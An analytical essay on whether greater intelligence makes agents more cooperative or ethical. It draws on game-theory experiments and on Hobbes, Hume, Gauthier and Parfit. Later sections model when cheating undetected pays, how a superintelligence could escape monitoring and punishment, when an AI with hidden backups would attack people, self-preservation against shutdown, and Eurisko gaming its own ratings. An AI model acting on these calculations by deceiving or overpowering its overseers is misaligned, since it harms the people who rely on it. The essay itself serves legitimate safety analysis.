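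One explanation is that cooperation lasts only if both people keep cooperating. Test scores had no effect on whether people cooperated in the first round, but when both people had cooperated, higher scorers were more likely to cooperate again in the second. This result is suggestive at best, because it comes from only 51 observations and its size varied a lot with the statistical method.

These players knew that the tenth round was the last, yet the higher-scoring pairs cooperated more. Within the range of ability in this sample, greater intelligence did not lead people to reason backward from the last round and defect in the first.

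Al-Ubaydli and colleagues review earlier studies, which had mixed results. Twins who played 100 rounds against each other cooperated more if their average intelligence score was higher, with a correlation of 0.31. In a 150-round experiment with other pairs, the correlation was only 0.1 and could have been due to chance. Several studies of individuals found no clear relationship.

Garett Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, compared 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, a common admissions test.

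The main weakness is that Jones used each university's average score, and the students who took part may have scored quite differently. Universities with high averages also tend to have richer students and may differ in how much students trust one another. Jones reports that the result survived various statistical checks, but an average cannot show that the higher-scoring students were the ones who cooperated. The sorted groups are better evidence because the researchers tested the individual players.

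Jones suggests that more intelligent people cooperate because they are more patient and better at seeing what game they are in. His experiment with Al-Ubaydli and Weel gives little support to the patience explanation. They measured patience by asking people to choose between $10 the next day and a larger sum a week later. More patient people did not cooperate more overall, and patience had almost no relation to test scores. However, a choice about next week may be a poor measure of patience in a ten-round game that takes a few minutes.

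### When there is no next round

Intelligence could help people cheat as well as cooperate. Collins, in *Is intelligence at the root of cooperation?*, quotes a passage suggesting that it helps defectors more than cooperators, because defection requires trickery and deception. Games with a single round are a good test, since there are no later rounds in which a selfish player could benefit from having cooperated.

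In one such game, reviewed by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues, trainee truck drivers each started with $5. The first player could send the second player all of it or none, and the experimenter doubled whatever he sent. The second player could then send back up to $5, which the experimenter also doubled. Drivers who scored higher on an intelligence test were more likely to send their money as first players. As second players, they sent more than others did if the first player had sent his $5, and less if he had not.

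A selfish second player would keep everything, so sending money back is altruistic in the sense used here, and foresight does not explain it. But the higher scorers' generosity was conditional, and other researchers have not clearly replicated the finding. Among people aged 9 to 25, the correlation between test scores and returning money was a weak 0.17, which may have been due to chance. A University of Minnesota study found no significant relationship, and its estimate was slightly negative.

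In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept whatever is left, so trust plays no part. The results are mixed too. In 2013 Chia-Ching Chen and colleagues reported that students with higher SAT mathematics scores gave more, but that students with higher university grades gave less.

The strongest evidence for clever selfishness comes from Japan. In 2014 the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues reported on 446 residents of wealthy Tokyo suburbs who had played several games of this general kind. Thirty-one of them (about 7%) kept all the money every time. They tended to have high intelligence scores and to think decisions through. Another 39 were nearly as selfish but acted on impulse.

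The first group is strong evidence against any claim that intelligence guarantees generosity. These people seem to have understood that giving would bring them nothing, and they kept the money. But they were a small minority, and the finding does not show that most highly intelligent people act this way. The second group shows that people can also be selfish without thinking much about it.

### Intelligence and callous personalities

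Psychologists have also compared intelligence with the "dark triad" of personality traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined dozens of samples and found correlations close to zero. This gave little support to the idea that more intelligent people tend to have these traits, or to the opposite idea, that people manipulate others to make up for a lack of intelligence.

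A correlation near zero rules out a strong general tendency in either direction. Even if the true correlation were −0.1, people two standard deviations above the mean in intelligence (roughly the top 2%) would average only 0.2 standard deviations below the mean on the trait, and many of them would still be callous. If intelligence reliably made people care about others, the correlation should be clearly negative.

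But a correlation near zero doesn't show that intelligence has no effect. It could make some people more considerate and others more calculating, and the two effects could cancel out. Most of these studies rely on questionnaires, and a clever manipulator may know which answers to avoid.

### Foresight or concern for others

Most of the laboratory evidence fits the explanation that higher scorers cooperate more because they have foresight and can stick to a plan. In the sorted groups, they cooperated more only after some experience, and mainly where cooperation was profitable. They punished defection at least as quickly as lower scorers did. When Proto and colleagues asked participants afterward whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. Two questions are a crude measure of motive, but the answers give no sign that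 the higher scorers cared more.

The same researchers also sorted some groups by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. More agreeable people cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before they had learned anything about the others. The difference mostly disappeared as the less agreeable groups learned to cooperate too, and intelligence mattered more later on.

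Researchers have also tried to reduce people's mental capacity temporarily, which comes closer to testing cause and effect. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe a four-player prisoner's dilemma in which some players had to remember a seven-digit number and others only two digits. Those with less to remember cooperated somewhat more in the early rounds, then shifted to defection faster in the last five. The evidence is limited, since it comes from only 15 runs of the game. But the result fits the idea that spare mental capacity helps people act on their interests, because the reason to cooperate disappears as the end approaches. Greater concern for others would not explain the faster shift to defection.

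The truck drivers are the best reason to think that foresight doesn't fully explain why more intelligent people cooperate more. They may have cared about treating a trusting partner fairly, or they may have carried over a habit that serves them well in ordinary life, where people usually meet again. Habit is plausible because, in the sorted groups, higher scorers took less time to cooperate than to defect, as though cooperation had become their default. This resembles Goertzel's suggestion that people act ethically mostly out of habit, except that here the more intelligent players formed the habit more readily.

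### Beyond the human range

The forum post *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* objects that Jones's findings cover only humans and so have no implications for minds without human motivations. The objection is right about generosity. The drivers who returned money had grown up among other people and learned what those people expect of them. A different kind of mind might reason equally well but have no inclination to return anything.

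The findings about foresight should generalize better, because they depend less on what the players want. A more capable agent should make fewer mistakes carrying out a strategy that benefits it, whatever its final goals are.

The higher scorers in Heidelberg, who had estimated IQs of about 102 to 127, cooperated more partly because they made fewer errors. Once an agent makes no errors, more intelligence cannot improve its cooperation in this way, but it can still help the agent work out when a relationship is about to end or which partners it can safely exploit.

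## Whether a clever agent should cheat when it can get away with it

Honesty can be the policy that serves an agent's interests best overall and still leave it worse off on particular occasions. An agent that could identify those occasions would do best by cheating only then. Plato, Thomas Hobbes and David Hume each discussed a version of this problem.

### Gyges, the Foole and the knave

In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a gold ring that can make him invisible. Gyges then seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon thinks that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would soon behave alike. On his account, people agreed to have laws because they could not wrong others with impunity and did not want others to wrong them, so anyone who could do wrong safely would have no reason to keep that agreement.

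Glaucon doesn't really need the ring. He goes on to compare the perfectly unjust man to a skilled pilot or physician, who knows the limits of his powers, stays within them and recovers when he slips. Such a man commits the greatest wrongs and has the best reputation for justice. So the oldest version of the challenge already treats successful injustice as a matter of skill. (Plato's own answer is that injustice damages the soul of the unjust person, which is a claim about how well his life goes and not about his chances of escaping punishment.)

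Hobbes gives his version of the question in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of Other Laws of Nature". He imagines a "Foole" (fool) who believes there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but he asks why he should keep one when breaking it would be better for him. His best example is a prize, such as a kingdom, so large that the winner no longer needs to fear anyone else.

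Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) describes a subtler character, the "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy but "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". He steals only when it adds a lot to his fortune and does no great damage to society. Hume thinks this problem arises only for justice, which includes respecting property and keeping promises. He considers it obvious that kindness and good manners benefit the people who have them.

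The knave depends on his own judgment, so his case shows most clearly what greater intelligence would change. Suppose a mechanic has 100 customers, and 60 of them never check their bills. If he pads a bill, he gains $100 when the customer doesn't check and loses $500 in future business when the customer does. Padding every bill would gain him $6,000 and lose him $20,000. If he can tell with 70% accuracy which customers check, he will pad the bills of 42 who don't and 12 who do, and end up $1,800 worse off than if he had been honest. He breaks even at about 77% accuracy, and at 90% he will end up $3,400 better off.

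Better foresight could therefore make this mechanic more honest, then less. At first he pads every bill because he thinks only of the $100. With some foresight, he notices that he is losing customers and stops. With more foresight, he learns which customers he can safely cheat and starts padding their bills again. Waser's argument from foresight accounts for the first change but not the second.

### The risk of a mistake

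Hobbes replies that the Foole cannot count on getting away with breaking a covenant. He considers only covenants where the other side has already done its part or some power can enforce the agreement, because he thinks mutual promises without any security do not bind anyone. He argues that a lucky escape does not make an act reasonable if it was likely to ruin the person who did it. Nobody can survive a state of war without allies, and someone who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive the people who help him. No group would admit him or keep him except by mistake, so his survival would depend on a mistake he could not foresee.

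The weakest premise in Hobbes's reply to the Foole is that nobody can foresee other people's mistakes, since con artists regularly do. Hobbes also assumes that breaking a covenant reveals what the breaker thinks of covenants, but it can reveal this only to people who discover the breach. The Foole denies justice in his heart and only sometimes aloud, and the reply works much better against a Foole who denies it aloud.

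An agent that rarely errs may still have reason to be careful, because the penalty Hobbes describes is expulsion, and being caught once is enough to incur it. An agent with a 1% chance of being caught each time it cheats has a 63% chance of being caught at least once in 100 offenses. If it becomes ten times better at avoiding discovery but also cheats ten times as often, the risk stays about the same. A machine that makes thousands of deals a day would need an extremely low chance of being caught each time to cheat safely in many of them.

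The agent could instead cheat rarely and only for large prizes, but that is what Hobbes's Foole recommended. Hobbes replies that an attempt to seize a kingdom will probably fail, and that if it succeeds, it teaches others to overthrow the new ruler in the same way. An agent that predicts well enough could avoid the first problem by waiting until it is likely to succeed. The second applies even if the usurper makes no mistakes, although it matters only if somebody else is strong enough to follow the example.

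Hume also expects that knaves who intend to cheat moderately and in secret will sooner or later give in to some temptation and permanently lose everyone's trust. This is a failure of self-control, which intelligence may well help prevent. In the experiments by Proto and colleagues, participants with higher intelligence scores were less likely to ruin a profitable arrangement for two extra points. But the same self-control would help a knave wait for a safe opportunity to cheat.

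Hume admits that it would be hard to satisfy anyone who thinks the knave's reasoning needs an answer. He appeals mainly to the honest person's peace of mind and aversion to treachery, rather than to the risk of knaves getting caught. He offers little to someone who feels no such aversion, and an intelligent mind need not feel it.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on conscience or bad luck. He compared two kinds of agent in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever gets it the most of what it wants. A constrained maximizer usually does the same, but it keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with someone it expects to cooperate, even when it would get more by cheating.

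A constrained maximizer would keep its side of a bargain even if the other side had already done its part, they would never meet again and nobody else would ever know, so it is doing more than protecting its reputation. People who can recognize constrained maximizers will make agreements only with them, just as a lender prefers borrowers who would repay even if unwatched. A constrained maximizer gives up what it could gain by cheating, but it gets many more chances to cooperate, so an agent might choose this disposition for purely selfish reasons.

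Whether a clever agent should cheat depends on how well agents can recognize each other. Gauthier sets the payoff at 1 for exploiting a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection, and 0 for being exploited. Let *r* be the share of agents who are constrained. When two constrained agents meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*; otherwise they both defect. When a constrained agent meets a straightforward one, the straightforward one fools and exploits it with probability *q*; otherwise they both defect.

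Any agent can get 1/3 from mutual defection. Compared with that, a constrained agent gains 1/3 when it cooperates with another constrained agent and loses 1/3 when a straightforward one fools it. On average it gets

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward agent gains 2/3 whenever it fools a constrained one, so on average it gets

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The constrained agent does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*. Dividing by *rq* gives

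*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*.

If half of all agents are constrained, the right-hand side is 3, so constrained agents must be more than three times as likely to recognize one another as to be exploited by a cheat. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, constrained agents average about 0.42 and straightforward agents about 0.37. If *q* rises to 0.3, constrained agents drop to 0.38 and straightforward agents rise to 0.43.

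The threshold rises steeply when constrained agents are rare. If only one agent in ten is constrained, the ratio must exceed 11, and a single constrained agent among cheats can only lose. Like the argument from repeated games, Gauthier's argument therefore gives people a reason to stay honest where many others are honest, but no reason to be the first to do so. The threshold also rises when there is less to gain from cooperating. If mutual cooperation yielded 1/2 instead of 2/3, the required ratio at *r* = 1/2 would double to 6.

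### Seeming honest

The obvious objection is that an agent would do even better if it only seemed constrained, because it would get into every agreement and break each one when it was safe.

Gauthier answers that people cannot freely choose how they seem. He thinks real people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their intentions imperfectly but better than by guessing. If so, someone who decides to become a cheat will start to look more like one. Constrained agents also have a strong reason to get better at spotting cheats, because an agent that cannot spot them does not benefit from constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

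This answer is reasonable for people of roughly equal ability, but not for one unusually good liar. Suppose that constrained agents always recognize one another and that ordinary cheats never fool them. Each constrained agent then averages 1/3 + *r*/3. A newcomer who fools constrained agents with probability *s* averages 1/3 + 2*rs*/3, which is more whenever *s* is above 1/2, whatever share *r* of the others is constrained. In this model, an agent that can deceive honest people more than half the time therefore has no reason to be honest.

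Since *p* and *q* depend on the abilities of both sides, the model does not predict that more intelligence will lead to more honesty. Constraint will still benefit agents if everyone becomes better at detecting lies as fast as the best liars improve, but it will not benefit an agent that becomes much better at deceiving others than they are at detecting its lies.

### When being self-interested is bad for you

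In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes two ways in which a person can end up worse off by pursuing his own good. One is incompetence. If he steals whenever he believes he will escape, but the police often catch him, honesty would have been better for him. Parfit does not find this case very interesting, because the fault is in the person and not in the aim. Hobbes's reply relies on this kind of failure, which more skill would prevent.

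In the other kind of case, the person makes no mistakes. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver is a stranger, and he promises her a large reward when they reach his house if she drives him there. He cannot lie convincingly, because he blushes or his voice gives him away. He is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying her will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. She can tell, so she leaves him in the desert for the night.

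He could not solve the problem by deciding to keep his promise, because he cannot decide to do something he knows he will not do. He would have to become someone who keeps promises even when breaking them would be better for him. Parfit calls the self-interest theory "indirectly self-defeating" for people in this position, but he does not think this refutes it, because anyone who wants his life to go as well as possible has reason to make himself trustworthy if he can.

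This case supports the claim that being ethical is in an agent's own interest more strongly than anything in Hobbes's reply, because even a flawless reasoner can be stranded. But it still depends on the agent being unable to lie convincingly, since a good liar would get the ride and keep the money.

Parfit has another example that doesn't depend on trust. Kate is a writer who cares so much about her books that she overworks, collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less. But she would do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her, which would make her even less happy. Being able to lie perfectly would not help her. If caring about other people is like caring about books, a person may be better off caring about others even if this sometimes leads him to act against his own interests, and even if he could cheat them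 all undetected.

Gauthier and Parfit disagree about whether it is rational for the driver to pay once he reaches his door. Parfit argues that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In a case he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens a man to make him open a safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him briefly so irrational that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. By the same reasoning, it could be rational for the driver to become trustworthy even though paying the reward is irrational by the standard of self-interest.

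Gauthier holds that paying is itself rational. The philosopher Stephen Darwall separates two claims in Gauthier's argument: that agents should accept the theory of constrained maximization, and that the theory is correct. The first does not obviously establish the second. It may be good for a nervous patient to believe that an operation carries no risk, but that doesn't make the belief true. By 2013 Gauthier had given up the idea that rational cooperation is maximization under a constraint.

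The dispute matters for highly intelligent agents because they are likely to reconsider their promises. If Gauthier was right, the driver will still find good reason to keep his promise however long he thinks about it. But if Parfit is right, a driver who thinks carefully at the door will conclude that paying is a mistake from his own point of view, and he will pay only if his disposition to keep promises overrides that conclusion.

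### Emotions as commitments

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions hold people to commitments that calculation alone would lead them to break. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating has a reason not to cheat even when it is safe. People also think twice before cheating someone who gets furious when cheated, because he will retaliate even when doing so hurts him more than it helps. These feelings also show in the face and voice, which are hard to control. In experiments by Frank and two colleagues, people who had talked with strangers for half an hour predicted better than chance which of them would defect in a single prisoner's dilemma.

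If Frank is right, human beings already have a rough version of what Parfit's driver needed. In Gauthier's model, guilt supplies the constraint and blushing raises *p* relative to *q*. Frank's account would also explain why Hume's honest person does not have to work out whether each theft is safe.

Waser likewise wants moral emotions that overrule calculation. He thinks many people distrust "cold, emotionless" machines and people because they fear that clever reasoning will serve as an excuse for selfish acts. But he also cites the biologist Robert Trivers's view that humans evolved to deceive themselves in order to cheat and get away with it. This is a problem for Frank, because a man who sincerely believes he will repay a loan shows no sign of lying when he asks for it, and he may find a sincere excuse when payment is due.

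People cannot switch off their guilt at will, but a machine that can rewrite itself might be able to. Waser describes Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that discovered new rules of thumb and rated their worth. One rule reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put a small piece of code where the rest of the program could not change it. A machine's guilt would need similar protection, and anyone relying on that guilt would need a way to verify the protection.

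### Cooperating in a single round

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that truly rational players should cooperate in a symmetrical prisoner's dilemma. Each knows that the other faces the same problem and reasons equally well, so both will make the same choice. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for both. He called this reasoning superrationality.

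Hofstadter tried it on 20 friends, many of them scientists. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their games with all 19 others. The payoffs were the same as in Ana and Ben's stamp swaps, but in dollars. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57. Most of these clever people either didn't find his argument or found it and didn't believe it.

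They may have had good grounds for not believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the dispute using a player who faces an exact replica of himself. If he treats his own choice as evidence of what the replica will do, he should cooperate. This can hold even if the replica is inexact. With these payoffs, if the other player makes the same choice with probability *c*, the expected value of cooperating is 3*c* and that of defecting is *c* + 5(1 − *c*), so cooperating is better when *c* is above 5/7, or about 71%. The opposing argument is that his choice does not cause the replica's, so he should defect, because he gets more by defecting whatever the replica does. Philosophers still disagree about what rationality requires here, though not about the arithmetic, and it is hard to see why a more intelligent agent would necessarily agree with Hofstadter.

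In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who submit programs instead of choosing moves, where each program can read the other's text before it moves. Suppose Ana submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, both get 3. If he submits anything else, her program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. Even someone who rejects superrationality can accept this result, because the text Ben writes actually affects what Ana's program does.

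Comparing texts is a crude test, since one extra space would end the cooperation. The philosopher Peter Danielson had earlier built simulated agents that can read and run each other's code, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This lets different programs cooperate, but if each waits to find out what the other will do, neither may ever move. Danielson wrote workable approximations of two strategies. His constrained maximizer cooperates if the other agent would cooperate in return. His reciprocal cooperator also requires that the other agent would defect if the reciprocal cooperator did not cooperate.

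With Ana and Ben's payoffs, these agents and two simpler ones would score as follows. Each row shows one agent's payoffs against the agents named at the top of the columns.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Constrained maximizer | Reciprocal cooperator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Always defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Constrained maximizer** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
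| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Both of Danielson's agents beat the constant defector, so conditional cooperation benefits an agent even in a single round. But the reciprocal cooperator does best, and its whole advantage over the constrained maximizer comes from exploiting the agent that always cooperates. That agent would cooperate however it was treated, so a selfish agent gains nothing by treating it well. If self-interest leads agents who can read one another to this kind of ethics, their ethics doesn't protect anyone who is unconditionally kind.

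These results also assume that the agent will run the program it shows. Announcing a good intention is not enough, because the other player has no reason to expect the agent to carry it out once the agent would benefit from ignoring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that transparent agents may be better off if they can bind themselves irrevocably in advance. An agent that could show one program and run another would be in the same position as the good liar in the desert.

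### Fixed rules and better prediction

Waser gives a different reason for an intelligent agent not to look for exceptions. He believes the consequences of an act are ultimately what matter. But because no entity can reliably predict the future, he thinks fixed rules must often replace calculating the consequences case by case. He also thinks some of these rules must be unbreakable.

A rule against padding bills saves the mechanic money if his predictions are less than about 77% accurate, and costs him money above that. The rule pays only if his errors would cost more than the successful exceptions would bring in, so the fact that everyone makes some errors isn't enough to make it pay. Better prediction makes the rule less likely to pay, so the argument weakens as prediction improves.

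It may not weaken as fast as the mechanic's numbers imply. Much of what an agent has to predict is the behavior of other agents, who may be improving as well. If the mechanic's customers all buy a device that checks repair bills, he will need to know far more to find a bill he can safely pad. Waser also points out that speed can leave less time to detect and correct errors, so an agent that thinks and acts faster could do more damage before noticing a mistake. An agent that stands to gain from an exception is also a biased judge of whether the exception is safe. Intelligence does not obviously remove that bias, since a more intelligent agent can also come up with justifications more easily.

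A rule against cheating can also be worth following for a very accurate agent when getting caught is very expensive. If each customer who caught the mechanic cost him $20,000 instead of $500, he would need to be right more than 99% of the time before selective padding earned him more than honesty.

But Parfit's driver needed a rule even though his foresight was good. He knew that he would not pay once he got home, and the other driver could tell. A rule that he could not break would have let the other driver predict that he would pay. This reason for having rules gets stronger as other people get better at reading him, however good his own foresight is. It disappears only if they can no longer read him or he no longer needs the ride.

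## What changes when one agent is far more powerful than the rest

### Hobbes and Hume on equality

Ana cooperated with Ben because he could make her later rounds worse. Arguments from mutual advantage generally assume that nobody is much stronger than everyone else combined, and Hobbes states this assumption in *Leviathan*. He claims that people are by nature so equal that "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks they are even more equal in mind, because practical judgment comes from experience, and people who spend equal time on something gain equal experience of it.

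Neither claim would obviously hold for an advanced machine. A machine that keeps copies of itself in many places would survive a plot that destroyed one of them, and if the copies could pool what they learn, it could gain a century of experience in a week.

Hobbes thinks this equality makes war dangerous to everyone, and that the danger gives people a reason to make peace. Under his second law of nature, a person should give up his right to everything only if others do so too, and only as far as he thinks peace and his own defense require. Someone already safe from everyone else would not have to give up anything. Hobbes even says that, without a common power to keep order, the most reasonable way for people to become safe is to master as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until no one else is powerful enough to threaten them. Later in the book he considers a man with irresistible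 power and sees no reason why such a man should not have ruled everyone as he pleased.

Hume reached a similar conclusion about justice. *Hume on Resentment* discusses a passage in which he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He says our dealings with them would not be a society, because society "supposes a degree of equality". They could obey us, hand over their possessions and resent their position, but they would have no part in the conventions that create rights and duties, and those conventions would not protect them.

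Hume thought that humanity would still oblige us to treat these creatures gently. That obligation comes from our feelings about them, since by assumption we have nothing to fear from them. A powerful mind without such feelings would have neither sympathy nor fear as a reason to be gentle. Hume also remarked that Europeans had been tempted to think they were this superior to American Indians, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. Better judgment might correct an agent that overestimates its superiority, but an agent that really is this superior would have no such mistake to correct.

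### Monitoring, punishment and reward

Fox and Shulman raise this problem for artificial intelligence. An AI has a direct instrumental motive for benevolence only if others can monitor, punish and reward it, and according to Cannon's account of Fox's talk, people may be unable to do any of these with a superintelligence. Waser's argument about villagers with pitchforks faces a similar objection, which he sums up by asking what happens when "puny humans can't threaten" the AI.

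Extending the condition for Ana's honesty with changing partners shows how these three abilities work together. As before, *d* is the discount factor and *q* is the chance that a later partner knows she has cheated. If cheating gains her *t* in each round, and partners who know can reduce her payoff by *h*, honesty is at least as good for her when

*d* × *q* × *h* ≥ *t*.

In the original game, *t* was 2 and *h* was 4. Better monitoring raises *q*, harsher punishment raises *h*, and better rewards for cooperation lower *t*.

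Because the terms multiply, weak monitoring and weak punishment compound each other. Suppose *d* = 0.9, partners learn of Ana's cheating only half the time, and they can impose only half of the old penalty. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.9, below the 2 that honesty requires. Whenever *q* × *h* is less than 2, Ana does better by cheating, no matter how patient she is. Waser's foresight would not change this, because it cannot make the penalties larger.

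More power could change all three quantities for the worse. An agent that hides its actions well lowers *q*, one that defends itself well lowers *h*, and one that can produce what other people used to supply loses less when they stop cooperating.

### Trade or conflict

A strong agent might also be able to win a conflict but not be certain of winning. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that how likely an AI is to attack people depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, compared with attacking and winning or attacking and losing. He concludes that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in these uncertain cases than when an AI is very powerful. An AI that is less likely to win is less dangerous if it attacks and has less reason to attack.

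Some made-up numbers show how the comparison works. Say that winning is worth 1 to the AI, losing is worth 0, and peaceful trade is worth 0.3. If its chance of winning is *p*, conflict is worth *p* on average, so it does better by fighting when *p* is above 0.3. In general, conflict is the better choice when

*p* > (trade − losing)/(winning − losing).

| Situation | Winning | Losing | Trade | Conflict pays above |
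|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Trade is worth twice as much | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Trade is worth nearly as much as winning | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Losing is less bad | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| Losing is much worse | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 65% |
| Fighting destroys a quarter of the prize | 0.75 | 0 | 0.3 | 40% |

An AI with hidden backups might be in the fourth situation, because a failed attack would not destroy it. It would then have reason to attack even if its chance of losing were just under seven in eight.

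Shulman suggests building systems whose demands people can satisfy with few resources, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. In a later abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman adds that agents with many different goals will tend to be averse to gambling with resources. Suppose that winning would bring an AI 100 units of resources and trade brings it 30. If every unit is equally valuable to it, it should fight when its chance of winning is above 30%. If the value of resources grows only with their square root, 30 units are worth about 55% as much as 100, so it should fight only when its chance is above 55%. An AI that could get 99% of everything it wants from 30 units would need a 99% chance of winning.

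These figures assume that people will keep their side of the bargain. If the last AI thinks there is a 40% chance that people will take its resources and shut it down, peace is worth only about 0.59 to it, and the threshold drops from 99% to 59%. Risk aversion gives the AI a reason to choose peace only if peace is the safer option.

The threshold also offers little protection against an agent whose power is growing. An AI with a 20% chance of winning today and a 99.9% chance in five years would do best to trade now and attack later. If people foresee this, they have reason to attack first, which gives the AI reason to worry about an attack. Hobbes described such mutual fear as a cause of war even among people who would be content within modest limits.

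An AI might escape this by changing its own goals while it is still weak. Imagine an AI that only wants to make paper clips, has just reached human-level intelligence, and realizes its programmers will probably switch it off. Like Parfit's stranded driver, it cannot make a promise they would believe. So it rewrites its goals to give their wishes the same weight as paper clips, because it expects to make more paper clips that way than if they switched it off.

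The AI would then still care about its programmers after they lost all power over it. This is the best argument that self-interest could make a very powerful agent benevolent, but the agent has to reason this way before it becomes powerful. The programmers must also be able to check that the change is real and that the AI cannot undo it. An AI that could fool them, or that became powerful too quickly to need their permission, would have no such reason to change.

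### What weaker minds could contribute

Waser replies to Fox and Shulman that many diverse minds do better than one immense mind, citing Scott Page's book *The Difference* (2008) on the benefits of diversity in groups. He also argues that a very large mind has trouble keeping its parts coordinated. A powerful agent would therefore benefit from having others around to notice what it misses.

Diversity helps even when some members of a group are much less able than others. Suppose that a machine's estimates are typically off by 2 and a person's by 10, and that their errors are independent. If the machine gives the person's estimate a suitably small weight, its typical error falls from 2 to about 1.96, though weighting the two estimates equally would make the error larger. If the person is typically off by 100, the best weighting reduces the machine's error by only about 0.0004.

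The machine can always gain something from another independent opinion, but as it improves, the gain becomes too small to justify devoting many resources to it. It could also get diverse opinions by building other machines that differ from itself. Even if it needs human opinions, it doesn't need to treat the people who supply them well, since many rulers have kept scholars captive for their knowledge.

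Waser also says that a safe machine must have an unbreakable emotional rule against wanting to be without a peer. He is thinking of the harm that agents with unmatched power do to a community, and he compares them to immense corporations and to governments captured by small groups of selfish people. But if every sufficiently intelligent mind could see that it benefits from having peers, designers would not need to give it this rule. His proposal makes more sense if unmatched power benefits the agent that has it and harms everyone else.

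Gains from trade are more robust than gains from extra opinions, because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can either design 100 bridges or check 100 contracts, while a person can design one bridge or check ten contracts. If the person checks ten contracts, the machine saves six minutes, enough to design ten more bridges. If it gives the person five of these designs and keeps five, both are better off than if they had worked alone.

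However, this argument assumes that the person will keep what he owns. If the food, land and energy that support him could run a second machine, that machine could check 100 contracts in the time he takes to check ten. The first machine would then gain more by taking his resources than by trading with him. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize Omohundro's argument about resources, and their model likewise predicts that rational agents will trade and cooperate only as long as they gain more from this than from the alternatives. Dealing with people also takes time and effort, and a very fast agent might lose more this way than it gains from their help.

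Biology has many examples of weak creatures that live safely alongside strong ones. Omohundro (2009), in *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that biologists and economists have come to emphasize cooperation as well as competition, often between the same parties. In one example of mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, small cleaner fish swim into the mouths of much larger fish to eat parasites. A larger fish could swallow the cleaners, but it cannot clean its own mouth and will need cleaning again.

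The cleaner fish survives because it supplies something its client needs repeatedly and can't easily get elsewhere. Horses were once in a similar position, but people kept far fewer of them after engines replaced them. Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply most of their energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Our cells need them, but mitochondria have lost most of their genes and can no longer live outside a cell. A human population that a powerful AI found useful might survive in a similarly reduced and dependent state.

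### Whether a ruthless superintelligence could last

Cannon doubts that a superintelligence without benevolence could last, and asks whether it could succeed in making money, winning wars or curing cancer if pursuing these goals destroyed the conditions that make them possible. This objection works for some of his examples. Money is worthless without anyone to accept it, so an AI that wanted to be rich would need other people, or at least other traders. But an AI that wanted there to be no cancer could get rid of everyone who might develop it. An AI that wanted to win chess games could play against weak programs of its own making, and one that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would not need anybody. Even the AI that needs other people needs them only to exist and trade, so it could still harm them, just as a farmer who depends on his cattle still sends them to slaughter.

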